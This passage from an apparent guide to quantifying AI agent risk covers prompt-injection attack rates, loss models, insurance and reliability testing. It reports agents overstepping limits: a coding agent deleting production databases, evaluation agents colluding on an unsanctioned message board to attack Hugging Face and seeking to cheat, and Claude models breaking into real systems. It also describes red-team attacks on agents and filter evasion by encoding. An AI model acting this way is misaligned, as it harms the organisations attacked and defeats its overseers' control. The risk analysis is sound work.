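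The argument is particularly strong for prompt injection by email. A stranger who emails someone else's agent seldom sees what it does with the message, so they get little feedback for improving the attack. Several discounts may also apply at once. Suppose 20% of campaigns succeed in a permissive test, one real attacker in five learns enough about the deployment to do as well, and the company stops half of those in time. The real success rate is then 2%.

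Some attackers can avoid these discounts by practising first. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider would have had to build the simulation themselves. Attacking the email company's product doesn't require one, because anyone can subscribe and practise on their own inbox without the victim seeing the failed attempts.

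The tests also leave out some methods available to real attackers. In the second competition, the attacker controlled one piece of text and could not follow up after the agent replied. Real attackers can send several messages, or combine an email with a shared document.

The company can measure the discount by comparing two sets of campaigns. In one, the attackers know the defences and have a copy of the agent. In the other, they know only what an outsider could find out, and the security staff respond as usual.

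### Use a scenario for each type of attacker

Because the success rate depends so much on the attacker, the company should replace its single rate with a separate rate for each type of attacker. In this invented example, it divides the 200 attack campaigns it faces each year into three groups and tests each group separately.

| Type of attacker | Campaigns a year | Test result | Upper bound per campaign | Successes a year, at most |
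| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunist who sends one known attack | 180 | 0 of 1,000 attacks succeeded | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Persistent outsider who rewrites and retries | 18 | 0 of 60 campaigns succeeded | 4.9% | 0.9 |
| Skilled team that rehearses on a copy | 2 | 3 of 30 campaigns succeeded | 23.9% | 0.5 |

The total is about 1.9 successful campaigns a year, about three times the 0.6 that the company got by applying the 0.3% rate to all 200 campaigns. Skilled teams run 1% of the campaigns but account for a quarter of the total. All three bounds hold at the same time in at least 85% of cases, if the tests match the attackers they represent.

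As with prevalence, the campaign counts are the least certain part of the table. The company can take the first count from its mail logs, but skilled teams are rare and try to stay hidden, so it should calculate the total for several possible numbers of skilled campaigns. If the agent gains the ability to make payments and attracts 20 skilled campaigns a year instead of two, the ceiling rises from 1.9 to 6.2, even though the agent resists each campaign as well as before.

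## Attach losses and work the whole calculation through

Every calculation so far has charged the email agent a flat $50,000 per breach, but real severities vary widely. One breach might leak a phone number that nobody misuses, while another redirects a payment of several million dollars. Insurers handle this with a frequency-severity model, which treats the annual loss as the sum of a random number of breaches, each with a random severity:

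annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of breaches in the year, and each X is the loss from one of them. If λ is the average of N, and severity does not depend on how many breaches there are, then

average annual loss = λ × average severity

This is the loss chain again, with λ in place of exposures times the breach rate.

To find the spread, divide the year into many short intervals, each with a small chance q of containing a breach. The variance of the loss in one interval is q times the average squared severity, minus a term in q² that is small enough to ignore. If the breaches are independent, the variances of the intervals add up:

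variance of annual loss = λ × average squared severity

Squaring gives large losses much more weight. In this invented example, the average severity is still $50,000, but most of it comes from one breach in 100.

| Severity | Share of breaches | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | 9% | $9,000 |
| $3.2 million | 1% | $32,000 |

At the email agent's ceiling of 0.6 breaches a year, the expected annual loss is $30,000 whether every breach costs $50,000 or severities follow the table. The standard deviation is about $39,000 in the first case and about $249,000 in the second.

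If a company estimated severity from 20 past breaches, there is an 82% chance that the sample would include none of the costliest kind, which cost $3.2 million each. In that case, the company would estimate the average cost of a breach at about $18,000.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most companies have fewer than 20 breaches to learn from, and that public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars. It suggests borrowing loss figures from similar incidents without AI, since a data leak costs much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. To find the top of the range of losses, it suggests having red-teamers look for the most sensitive data the agent can be made to leak or the largest transaction it can be made to carry out. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures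 AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Severity also depends on who is using the agent, so an average taken from one group of customers will be wrong for another. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated an insurer that charged every customer of one AI product the same price. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. No claims history for AI agents exists yet, so the researchers generated the losses from their own rules, which they based on public incidents. The direction of the pricing errors is therefore more reliable than their size.

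### Heavy tails and caps

A severity distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach costs more than x is

(m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. With m at $10,000 and a at 1.25, the average loss is again $50,000. Half of all breaches cost less than about $17,400, and the costliest 1% account for about 40% of the total. The variance formula can't be used here because the average squared severity is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

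If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite too. A company's running average loss would jump with each new record loss and never settle. Real losses have a limit, such as the money in the accounts that the agent can reach. But with a tail this heavy, the average depends mainly on that limit, and past breaches provide very little evidence about it.

The company can set the limit by restricting what the agent can do. The table gives the average severity for a minimum loss of $10,000.

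| Exponent a | No cap | Losses capped at $1 million | Losses capped at $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | $50,000 | $37,000 | $28,000 |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | $47,000 | $31,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $56,000 | $33,000 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | $68,000 | $36,000 |

Few companies have enough data to tell an exponent of 1.25 from one of 0.9. Without a cap, the average loss is $50,000 if the exponent is 1.25 and infinite if it is 0.9. With a cap of $100,000, the exponent makes little difference to the average, so a cap makes the average easier to estimate as well as lower.

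A cap has to cover everything the agent can do before someone stops it. A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't hold the loss to $10,000 if the agent can make 50 payments overnight, so the company also needs a daily total. Spending limits don't cap other kinds of damage. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. If the token had not allowed it to delete backups, the loss would have been capped at the time needed to restore the databases.

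Human review can also reduce the largest losses. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 records of real coding agents at work, estimated the loss each could have caused, and applied a rule under which a task went to review only if the expected saving exceeded the cost of reviewing it. The rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% while sending about 19% of tasks for review.

### When one cause produces many breaches

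Suppose the email company has 10,000 customers, each with one inbox. In one scenario, each inbox has an independent 1% chance of being breached during the year. In another, there is a 1% chance that a single attack breaches all 10,000 inboxes during the year, and otherwise there are no breaches. Both scenarios average 100 breaches and $5 million in losses a year.

| | Independent breaches | One shared attack |
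| --- | --- | --- |
| Average breaches a year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
| Years with no breach | Practically none | 99 in 100 |
| Loss reached in one year in 20 | $5.9 million | None |
| Loss reached in one year in 100 | $6.2 million | $500 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $6 million | $100 million |

A company that plans for the worst year in 20 would set aside nothing for the shared attack. It probably wouldn't discover this mistake from its own history, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss.

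Even a weak correlation between inboxes makes the number of breaches much more variable. If every pair of inboxes has a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (10,000 − 1) × r, the same factor that shrinks the effective size of a clustered test. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 101 and the standard deviation by about ten, to 100 breaches.

Taking on more customers does not dilute a shared attack. With independent breaches, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer falls from $4,975 for one customer to about $50 for 10,000. Xu and colleagues show that with a shared shock, it levels off at

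√(q(1 − q)) × (average loss with the shock − average loss without it)

where q is the chance of the shock. In this example it stays at $4,975 however many customers there are.

Agent failures are likely to share causes. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose victims. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also cite a flaw that exposed customer data in all agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares such failures with hurricanes, which have an outside trigger and a measurable strength. A faulty model update has neither, but it simultaneously reaches every company that uses the model.

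Trout and colleagues also give reasons why the danger may be modest for now. Developers often keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and providers patch flaws quickly. Attacks designed to spread through whole populations of agents have so far only been demonstrated and have not caused a major loss.

The clearest evidence that agents can fail together is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

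If the evaluation had 20,000 agents, 700 is 3.5% of them. If agents acted independently at that rate, we would expect about 19 attackers in any group of 533. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them, or at least 480, quickly joined in. Those 533 were not a random sample, and many agents had looked for ways to cheat because the evaluation had accidentally given them impossible tasks. But a shared fault in the tasks, shared models and a shared channel are common causes that a model of independent agents leaves out. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI to sort through the records and some of the agents may have taken part only briefly.

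The incident also shows a problem with multiplying the number of breaches by severity. The 700 agents attacked one company, so counting a full loss for each agent would count the same intrusion 700 times. But METR judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached alone. If so, severity depends on how many agents fail together, so the analyst should estimate one loss for the whole event.

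### Combine uncertain inputs

Multiplying the 95% ceilings on three inputs gives a ceiling on the expected loss, not the expected loss itself. That ceiling holds with at least 85% confidence. Each input can exceed its own ceiling up to 5% of the time, so at least one of the three does so up to 15% of the time, however their errors are related.

The product is often much too high, as with the bounds for the agent and its mail filter. It is better to give each input a probability distribution and run a simulation. The computer draws a number of attacks, a breach rate and an average severity, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The mean of the results is the expected loss, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

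In the invented example below, each input has a log-normal distribution and the three are independent. The last row is their product.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks a year | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Breach rate per attack | 0.008% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Average severity | $4,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $120 | $2,000 | $32,000 |

The mean is about $8,300, four times the median, because a few combinations of high values raise it. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives $240,000, which is 29 times the mean. The true figure would exceed $240,000 only about 0.2% of the time.

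That range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss. To get the range for next year's actual loss, the computer also has to draw the number of breaches and the severity of each. With these inputs, about five years in six would have no breach.

The simulation is only as good as its input distributions, and an analyst who invents them can make the answer look more precise than it is. The simulation also assumes that attack count and severity are independent, but attackers probably send more attacks to companies where a breach pays well. If the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.5, the mean loss would rise from $8,300 to about $12,600.

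### The email agent from start to finish

The next table shows the whole calculation for the email agent. The breach rate of 0.3% comes from the 1,000 clean trials, the figure for repeated attempts comes from the retry formula, and the 9.5% comes from the 30 campaigns that all failed. The last column gives the loss the company would reach about one year in 100, if breaches are independent except in the shared attack.

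| Assumption | Breaches a year | Loss at $5,000 each | Loss at $50,000 each | Loss at $500,000 each | One year in 100, at $50,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 attacked tasks, 0.3% each | 0.6 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 200 attackers, 15 equal-rate attempts each | 8.8 | $44,000 | $440,000 | $4.4 million | $800,000 |
| 200 adaptive campaigns, 9.5% each | 19 | $95,000 | $950,000 | $9.5 million | $1.45 million |
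| 1% chance of a shared attack on 10,000 inboxes | 100 | $500,000 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The three rows with 200 attackers are alternative estimates of the same threat, so the company should pick one and add the shared attack to it. With adaptive campaigns and a severity of $50,000, the total is $5.95 million a year. Accidental breaches need a separate line and, at a rate of one in a million tasks, would add $100,000.

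The figures also differ in what supports them. The $950,000 is an upper limit, and much of it reflects how few campaigns the company has run. If 300 campaigns had failed instead of 30, the limit would be about $100,000 for the same agent. Splitting the attackers into types, as in the earlier example with 1.9 breaches a year, gives about $95,000. The 1% chance of a shared attack is an untested assumption. The company would need 299 years without such an attack to support it from the record alone at 95% confidence.

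To find out which input matters most, the analyst can change one at a time and leave the others alone. Starting from the adaptive campaigns at $50,000 each:

- Varying the number of campaigns from 50 to 800 moves the expected loss from about $240,000 to $3.8 million, a factor of 16.
- Replacing the 9.5% with the single-attempt rate of 0.3% divides it by 32.
- Varying severity from $5,000 to $500,000 moves it by a factor of 100.
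- Adding the shared attack raises the expected loss about sixfold and the loss in the one-in-100 year more than 300-fold.

Severity therefore has the largest effect on the average here, and the shared attack has by far the largest effect on the bad year. This ranking depends on how wide the input ranges are. A company that had never measured prevalence would have to consider anything from 200 to 2 million attacks, and that input would then have a much larger effect than any other. The company in this example should find out what its past breaches cost and how quickly it could shut down every copy of the agent, rather than run another thousand trials.

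### Work backwards from a tolerable loss

A company often knows what it can afford to lose before it knows anything about its agent. It can then turn the chain around:

highest acceptable breach rate = tolerable loss / (exposures × severity)

The same rearrangement gives a limit on exposures or severity. Suppose the email company will tolerate an expected loss of $100,000 a year from adaptive campaigns.

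| Input to change | Inputs held fixed | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate per campaign | 200 campaigns, $50,000 each | 1% |
| Campaigns a year | 9.5% success, $50,000 each | 21 |
| Average severity | 200 campaigns, 9.5% success | About $5,300 |

Showing that the success rate is at most 1% would take the 299 clean campaigns calculated earlier. The company can't limit attackers to 21 campaigns, but it could offer the riskiest features to only a tenth of its customers. That works only if attacks fall in proportion, and attackers who want those features may concentrate on the customers who have them. A cap on severity is usually the quickest to put in place, though a low cap makes the agent less useful.

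The company can also combine them. If it caps each breach at $20,000, it only needs to show that the success rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 clean campaigns. The expected loss is then just under $100,000.

A limit on the average loss doesn't limit the loss in a bad year, so the company needs a separate calculation for that. If it could survive a loss of $5 million, a shared attack that causes $50,000 of losses per inbox must not reach more than 100 inboxes. The company would have to notice the attack and halt the agent everywhere before it had done more than 1% of its potential damage. Otherwise, the company would have to cap severity at $500 per inbox, a limit few useful email agents could meet.

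### Pass part of the loss to an insurer

Insurance changes who pays for a breach. A typical policy has a deductible D, which the customer pays first, and a limit C on what the insurer pays. For a breach of severity X, the insurer pays the part above D, up to C:

min(max(X − D, 0), C)

Suppose a company faces the losses in the three-level severity table, which average $50,000 per breach, and has a policy with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per breach. The insurer pays nothing for a $10,000 breach, $75,000 for a $100,000 breach, and $1 million for a $3.2 million breach. The insurer's payments average $16,750 per breach, which leaves the company with an average of $33,250. Of that, $22,000 comes from the rare $3.2 million breaches, because the company bears the $2.2 million above the limit, which is most of the loss.

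Insurers have to charge more than the expected payout because they too can have a bad year. Xu and colleagues use this premium:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + k × average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes

θ covers costs and profit, and k is the charge for the tail. With θ at 20% and k at 0.1, covering all the losses from the independent breaches on 10,000 inboxes would cost $6.6 million a year. Covering the shared attack would cost $16 million, although the expected loss is $5 million in both cases. In the researchers' simulations, raising the charge for the tail made insurers much more likely to collect enough to pay their claims, but fewer customers bought the cover.

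Trout and colleagues set out a similar pricing formula. It starts from severity, probability and usage, then adjusts for the design of the system, the industry and the risk of correlated losses. They recommend estimating the probability from test results until insurers have enough claims to build actuarial tables. They argue that these tables would quickly go out of date, and that insurers can use tests to distinguish two agents built on the same model. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported AIUC's plan for such a product, which would combine a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and liability cover priced according to how safe the system is.

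Published premiums are of little use for checking an estimate. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts them at between a few hundred dollars and several hundred thousand dollars a year. Nobody can work back from a premium to a breach rate without knowing the limit, deductible and number of tasks behind it.

Many insurers exclude the risk instead of pricing it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that American insurers can adopt. Its optional exclusions for generative AI carry a January 2026 edition date and apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. One form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A companion form, also titled *Exclusion* (ISO, 2025),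 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes all three kinds of harm from the main general liability policy, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Trout and colleagues note that this puts a chatbot that only answers questions in the same class as an agent that takes actions, although their risks differ greatly. The exclusions could matter to the email company if a customer sued it over leaked private details. A claim for a stolen payment would more likely be made under the company's cyber or crime policy, which may be worded differently.

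Insurers took up the exclusions quickly. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed AI exclusions of their own, and that US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes was seeing more and more requests to state regulators to use the ISO forms. In November Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to underwriters, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were removing cover for AI from policies faster than they were adding it.

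Other policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* explains that this "silent" cover can leave insurers paying for losses they never priced. Customers can't rely on it either. For example, it is unclear whether an AI system acting by itself fits a cyber policy's definition of an attacker, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The article also lists Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the sellers of AI-specific cover.

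Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone AI policies at $50 million. That would cover the email company's losses from adaptive campaigns many times over, but only a tenth of the $500 million loss from the shared attack. Some policies may pay less, because insurers control correlated losses partly by excluding failures that start with the model's supplier. The email company should therefore check whether its policy covers the shared attack before subtracting any insurance from its estimate.

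## Use other evidence and the deployment record

An agent may need a breach rate far lower than any test can show. Suppose the email agent could accidentally delete every customer's mail, at a cost of $500 million, and the company will tolerate an expected loss of $100,000 a year from this. At 2 million tasks a year, the breach rate must be at most one in 10 billion. Showing that would take about 30 billion clean trials, or 15,000 years of the agent's ordinary work.

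### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But with a uniform prior, a period without failure gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also be without failure. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of no failure in the next billion.

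Running many copies at once doesn't make testing fast enough to measure very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

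Software usually fails less often as testers remove its faults, but the common faults appear early and the rare ones take ever longer to find. This is a problem for some engineers' hope of extrapolating from debugging. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

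Testing is more practical when real exposures are rare and each trial is quick. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. The email agent is exposed to attacks much less often than to situations where it could cause an accident, so testing is more practical for attacks.

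Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The times below assume that 100 cars drive day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 1.6 million miles, 1 month |
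| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 51 million miles, 2.3 years |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles, 500 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. The last row uses

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The same formula applies to a new version of an agent. If the old version has a known breach rate of one in 10,000 and the new one is 20% better, showing the improvement takes about 1.2 million trials.

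Regulators have handled these limits differently. Certification rules for airliner software set no numerical target for errors and relied on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than was needed. Under British nuclear guidelines, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

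The email company can follow the nuclear example by keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. If this cuts the cost of a mass deletion from $500 million to $50,000, the acceptable breach rate rises from one in 10 billion to one in a million. Showing that the agent meets the new rate takes 3 million trials without a breach, instead of 30 billion for the old one.

### Count near misses

A company can also count a more common event that comes before the harm. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which keep most crashes from killing anyone. By Bishop's reading of the RAND graph, a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

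For the email agent, a near miss might be an attempt to send private data that the outgoing filter blocks. Suppose the company's logs show 20 attempts in a million tasks, all blocked. The upper bound on the attempt rate is then 29 per million tasks. The company also plants 3,000 forbidden messages and the filter catches them all, so it misses at most 0.1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one leak in 34 million tasks, about 100 times lower than the bound from a million tasks without a leak.

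That gain depends on the planted messages resembling the agent's own. If the agent sometimes encodes the data in a form the filter can't read, neither count will include those attempts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company has usually reviewed its agent's design and tested earlier versions, so it may have good reason to expect a low breach rate before the first trial. An ordinary Bayesian estimate needs a full prior, with a probability for every possible rate, and few people can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers including Littlewood and Bishop developed, needs only part of a prior and has four steps.

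1. State what you believe. The email company is 90% confident that its breach rate under attack is at most one in 10,000.
2. Consider every full prior that agrees with that statement.
3. Update each prior on the test results and find the one that gives the highest average breach rate. After a clean test, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate the statement allows, and the other 10% at a single higher rate.
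4. Report the average breach rate under that worst prior.

The higher rate has to be a compromise. An agent with a very high rate would almost certainly have failed the test, so the clean result rules it out, while a rate just above one in 10,000 would barely raise the average. For 1,000 clean trials, the worst choice is about 0.114%. An agent with that rate passes the test 32% of the time, and an agent with a rate of one in 10,000 passes 90.5% of the time. The average is therefore

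(0.9 × 0.905 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.114%) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.32) = 0.014%

With 200 attacks a year at $50,000 a breach, the expected loss is at most about $1,400, if the company's 90% confidence is justified.

| Confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 | Worst average rate before the test | Worst average rate after 1,000 clean trials | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
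| 50% | 50% | 0.038% | $3,800 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.014% | $1,400 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.010% | $1,000 |

The main objection is that the result depends mostly on the company's stated confidence. However many clean trials the company adds, the worst average never falls below one in 10,000, because the company supplied that number. The test also can't raise the worst-case confidence in the company's original claim. A prior with 90% of its weight at exactly one in 10,000 and 10% just above it also fits the company's statement. Agents with those two rates pass equally often, so confidence in the claim would stay at 90% after any number of clean trials. The test can only support weaker claims. For example, 1,000 clean trials raise the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000 from 90% to about 96%.

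Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with full priors. In their example, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and then gives it a 50% chance of running for a million hours. To reach 50%, the observer had to give it about a 46% chance before seeing it run.

Ignoring prior evidence would also be unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a system-safety mailing list post by a researcher who reworked the RAND calculation, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher asks what driving can add to the claims those precautions support, but agrees that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

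The company therefore has to give evidence for its 90%. If it relies only on its record with similar agents, it can follow Littlewood and Strigini and apply Laplace's (n + 1)/(n + 2) to whole agents instead of single trials. It would then need eight successful agents to reach 90%, and about 30,000 clean trials of each to show that its breach rate was below one in 10,000.

Doubts about the test itself need similar treatment. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that an assumption is true and treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. If the email company is 98% sure that its test matches real attacks, the 0.3% bound becomes 0.98 × 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.3%. Another thousand trials would hardly change that figure, so the company would learn more by checking how well the test matches real attacks.

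### Release the agent in stages

Deployment can supply the missing evidence, and a staged release limits the damage while that evidence accumulates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the step from test results to deployment, and point out that a test doesn't check it. Predicting from a record of real use relies on a weaker assumption, that future users and tasks will resemble past ones. That assumption can still fail if the first customers are cautious volunteers.

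Suppose the email company starts with 3,000 clean trials on ordinary tasks and wants to limit accidents. It lets each stage contain as many tasks as the whole record so far. After n clean tasks, the upper bound on the breach rate is 3/n, so the upper bound on expected breaches in the next n tasks is always three.

| Stages completed without a breach | Clean tasks in total | Upper bound on the breach rate | Tasks allowed in the next stage |
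| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 6 | 192,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 192,000 |
| 9 | 1,536,000 | 1 in 512,000 | 1,536,000 |

If three breaches would be too many, the company can make each stage a third as large. This lowers the ceiling to one breach but makes the release much slower.

With even odds of a breach in each doubling stage, the chance that all nine stages are clean is about 1 in 500. The company should therefore plan for a breach, for instance by making every deletion reversible during the early stages. It also has to decide in advance how to recalculate the bound after a breach.

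### Keep the bound valid under continuous checking

A company that watches a live agent will want to update its estimate at any time, so it needs an anytime-valid bound. A simple way to get one is to divide the permitted 5% error among the possible numbers of breaches, for example 2.5% for no breaches, 1.25% for one, 0.625% for two, and so on. The company then uses the Poisson distribution to find a constant for each number and divides that constant by the exposures so far.

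| Breaches so far | Constant for one planned check | Constant for checks at any time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 11.6 |

Suppose the true breach rate is p. With one breach on record, the bound of 6.38/n falls below p only when n exceeds 6.38/p. For that to happen, the agent must have had at most one breach in its first 6.38/p exposures, which has a probability of 1.25%. Checking more often cannot raise that probability, because breaches stay on the record. The error probabilities for all possible numbers of breaches add up to at most 5%.

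Suppose the first breach comes in the agent's 40,000th task. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most one in 6,300. If it had planned a single check at that point, it could have claimed at most one in 8,400, but the one-in-6,300 limit is valid whenever the company checks, as long as the breach rate stays constant.

### What a clean deployment record can miss

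Some breaches take months to discover, and others are never discovered. If the agent has done 100,000 tasks a month for a year and most breaches are discovered within 90 days, the company should count only the 900,000 older tasks. That gives an upper bound of one breach per 300,000 tasks. If the company's monitoring finds only half of all breaches, the bound becomes one per 150,000.

Changing the model makes the old record even less reliable as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a system. In a simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic used an automated auditor to try to provoke harmful behaviour from several of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, the later Claude Mythos 5 in 82%, and the still later Claude Opus 5 in 31%. A company relying on its record with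 Opus 4.7 would have badly underestimated the risk from Mythos 5.

Tests may not reveal such a change in time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training meant to teach it to respect limits. In Anthropic's tests at the time, the version without this training behaved only slightly worse, and the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake.

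The company can still use the old record as a partial prior. Suppose the previous model completed a million clean tasks, which bounds its failure rate at one in 333,000, and the company is 90% confident that the new model is no worse than that bound. After 1,000 clean trials of the new model, conservative Bayesian inference gives a worst-case expected failure rate of about one in 24,000. The old record helps only to the extent that the company can justify its 90% confidence.

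A clean record may also mean that skilled attackers are waiting for the agent to have more customers. Suppose a team must spend $100,000 preparing an attack that earns $500 per inbox. The attack isn't profitable until the agent has more than 200 customers. A company that released its agent to 100 customers could go years without seeing the attack, but at 10,000 customers it would earn $5 million.

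Staged release is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about attacks. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the nine stages in the table include only about 150 attacks. Even if every attack fails, the upper bound on the success rate is 2% per attack, which is weaker than the 0.3% bound from the original test. The company should pay skilled testers to attack the agent before each stage that makes it a more valuable target, with the larger prize in mind.

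### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Even a large record is hard to turn into a rate, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

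In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't appear to belong in the same count, because Anthropic found it in a separate set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| What the analyst counts | Breaches | Records searched | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
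| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents, first search | 3 | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Runs with a breach, first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Incidents, wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 53 million |

Six runs in the first search had a breach, but four of them were runs of one exercise that attacked the same organisation, so those four are not independent. The same outside partner also built the exercises behind all four incidents. The bounds are therefore only rough, but the choice of denominator matters far more than this lack of independence. The wider search has a much lower rate because it included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

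The rate would be much higher if the denominator included only runs with an open connection and no legitimate way to finish the task. Anthropic's simulated exercise recreated those conditions, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its 150 runs. The auditor's pressure probably raised that figure, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

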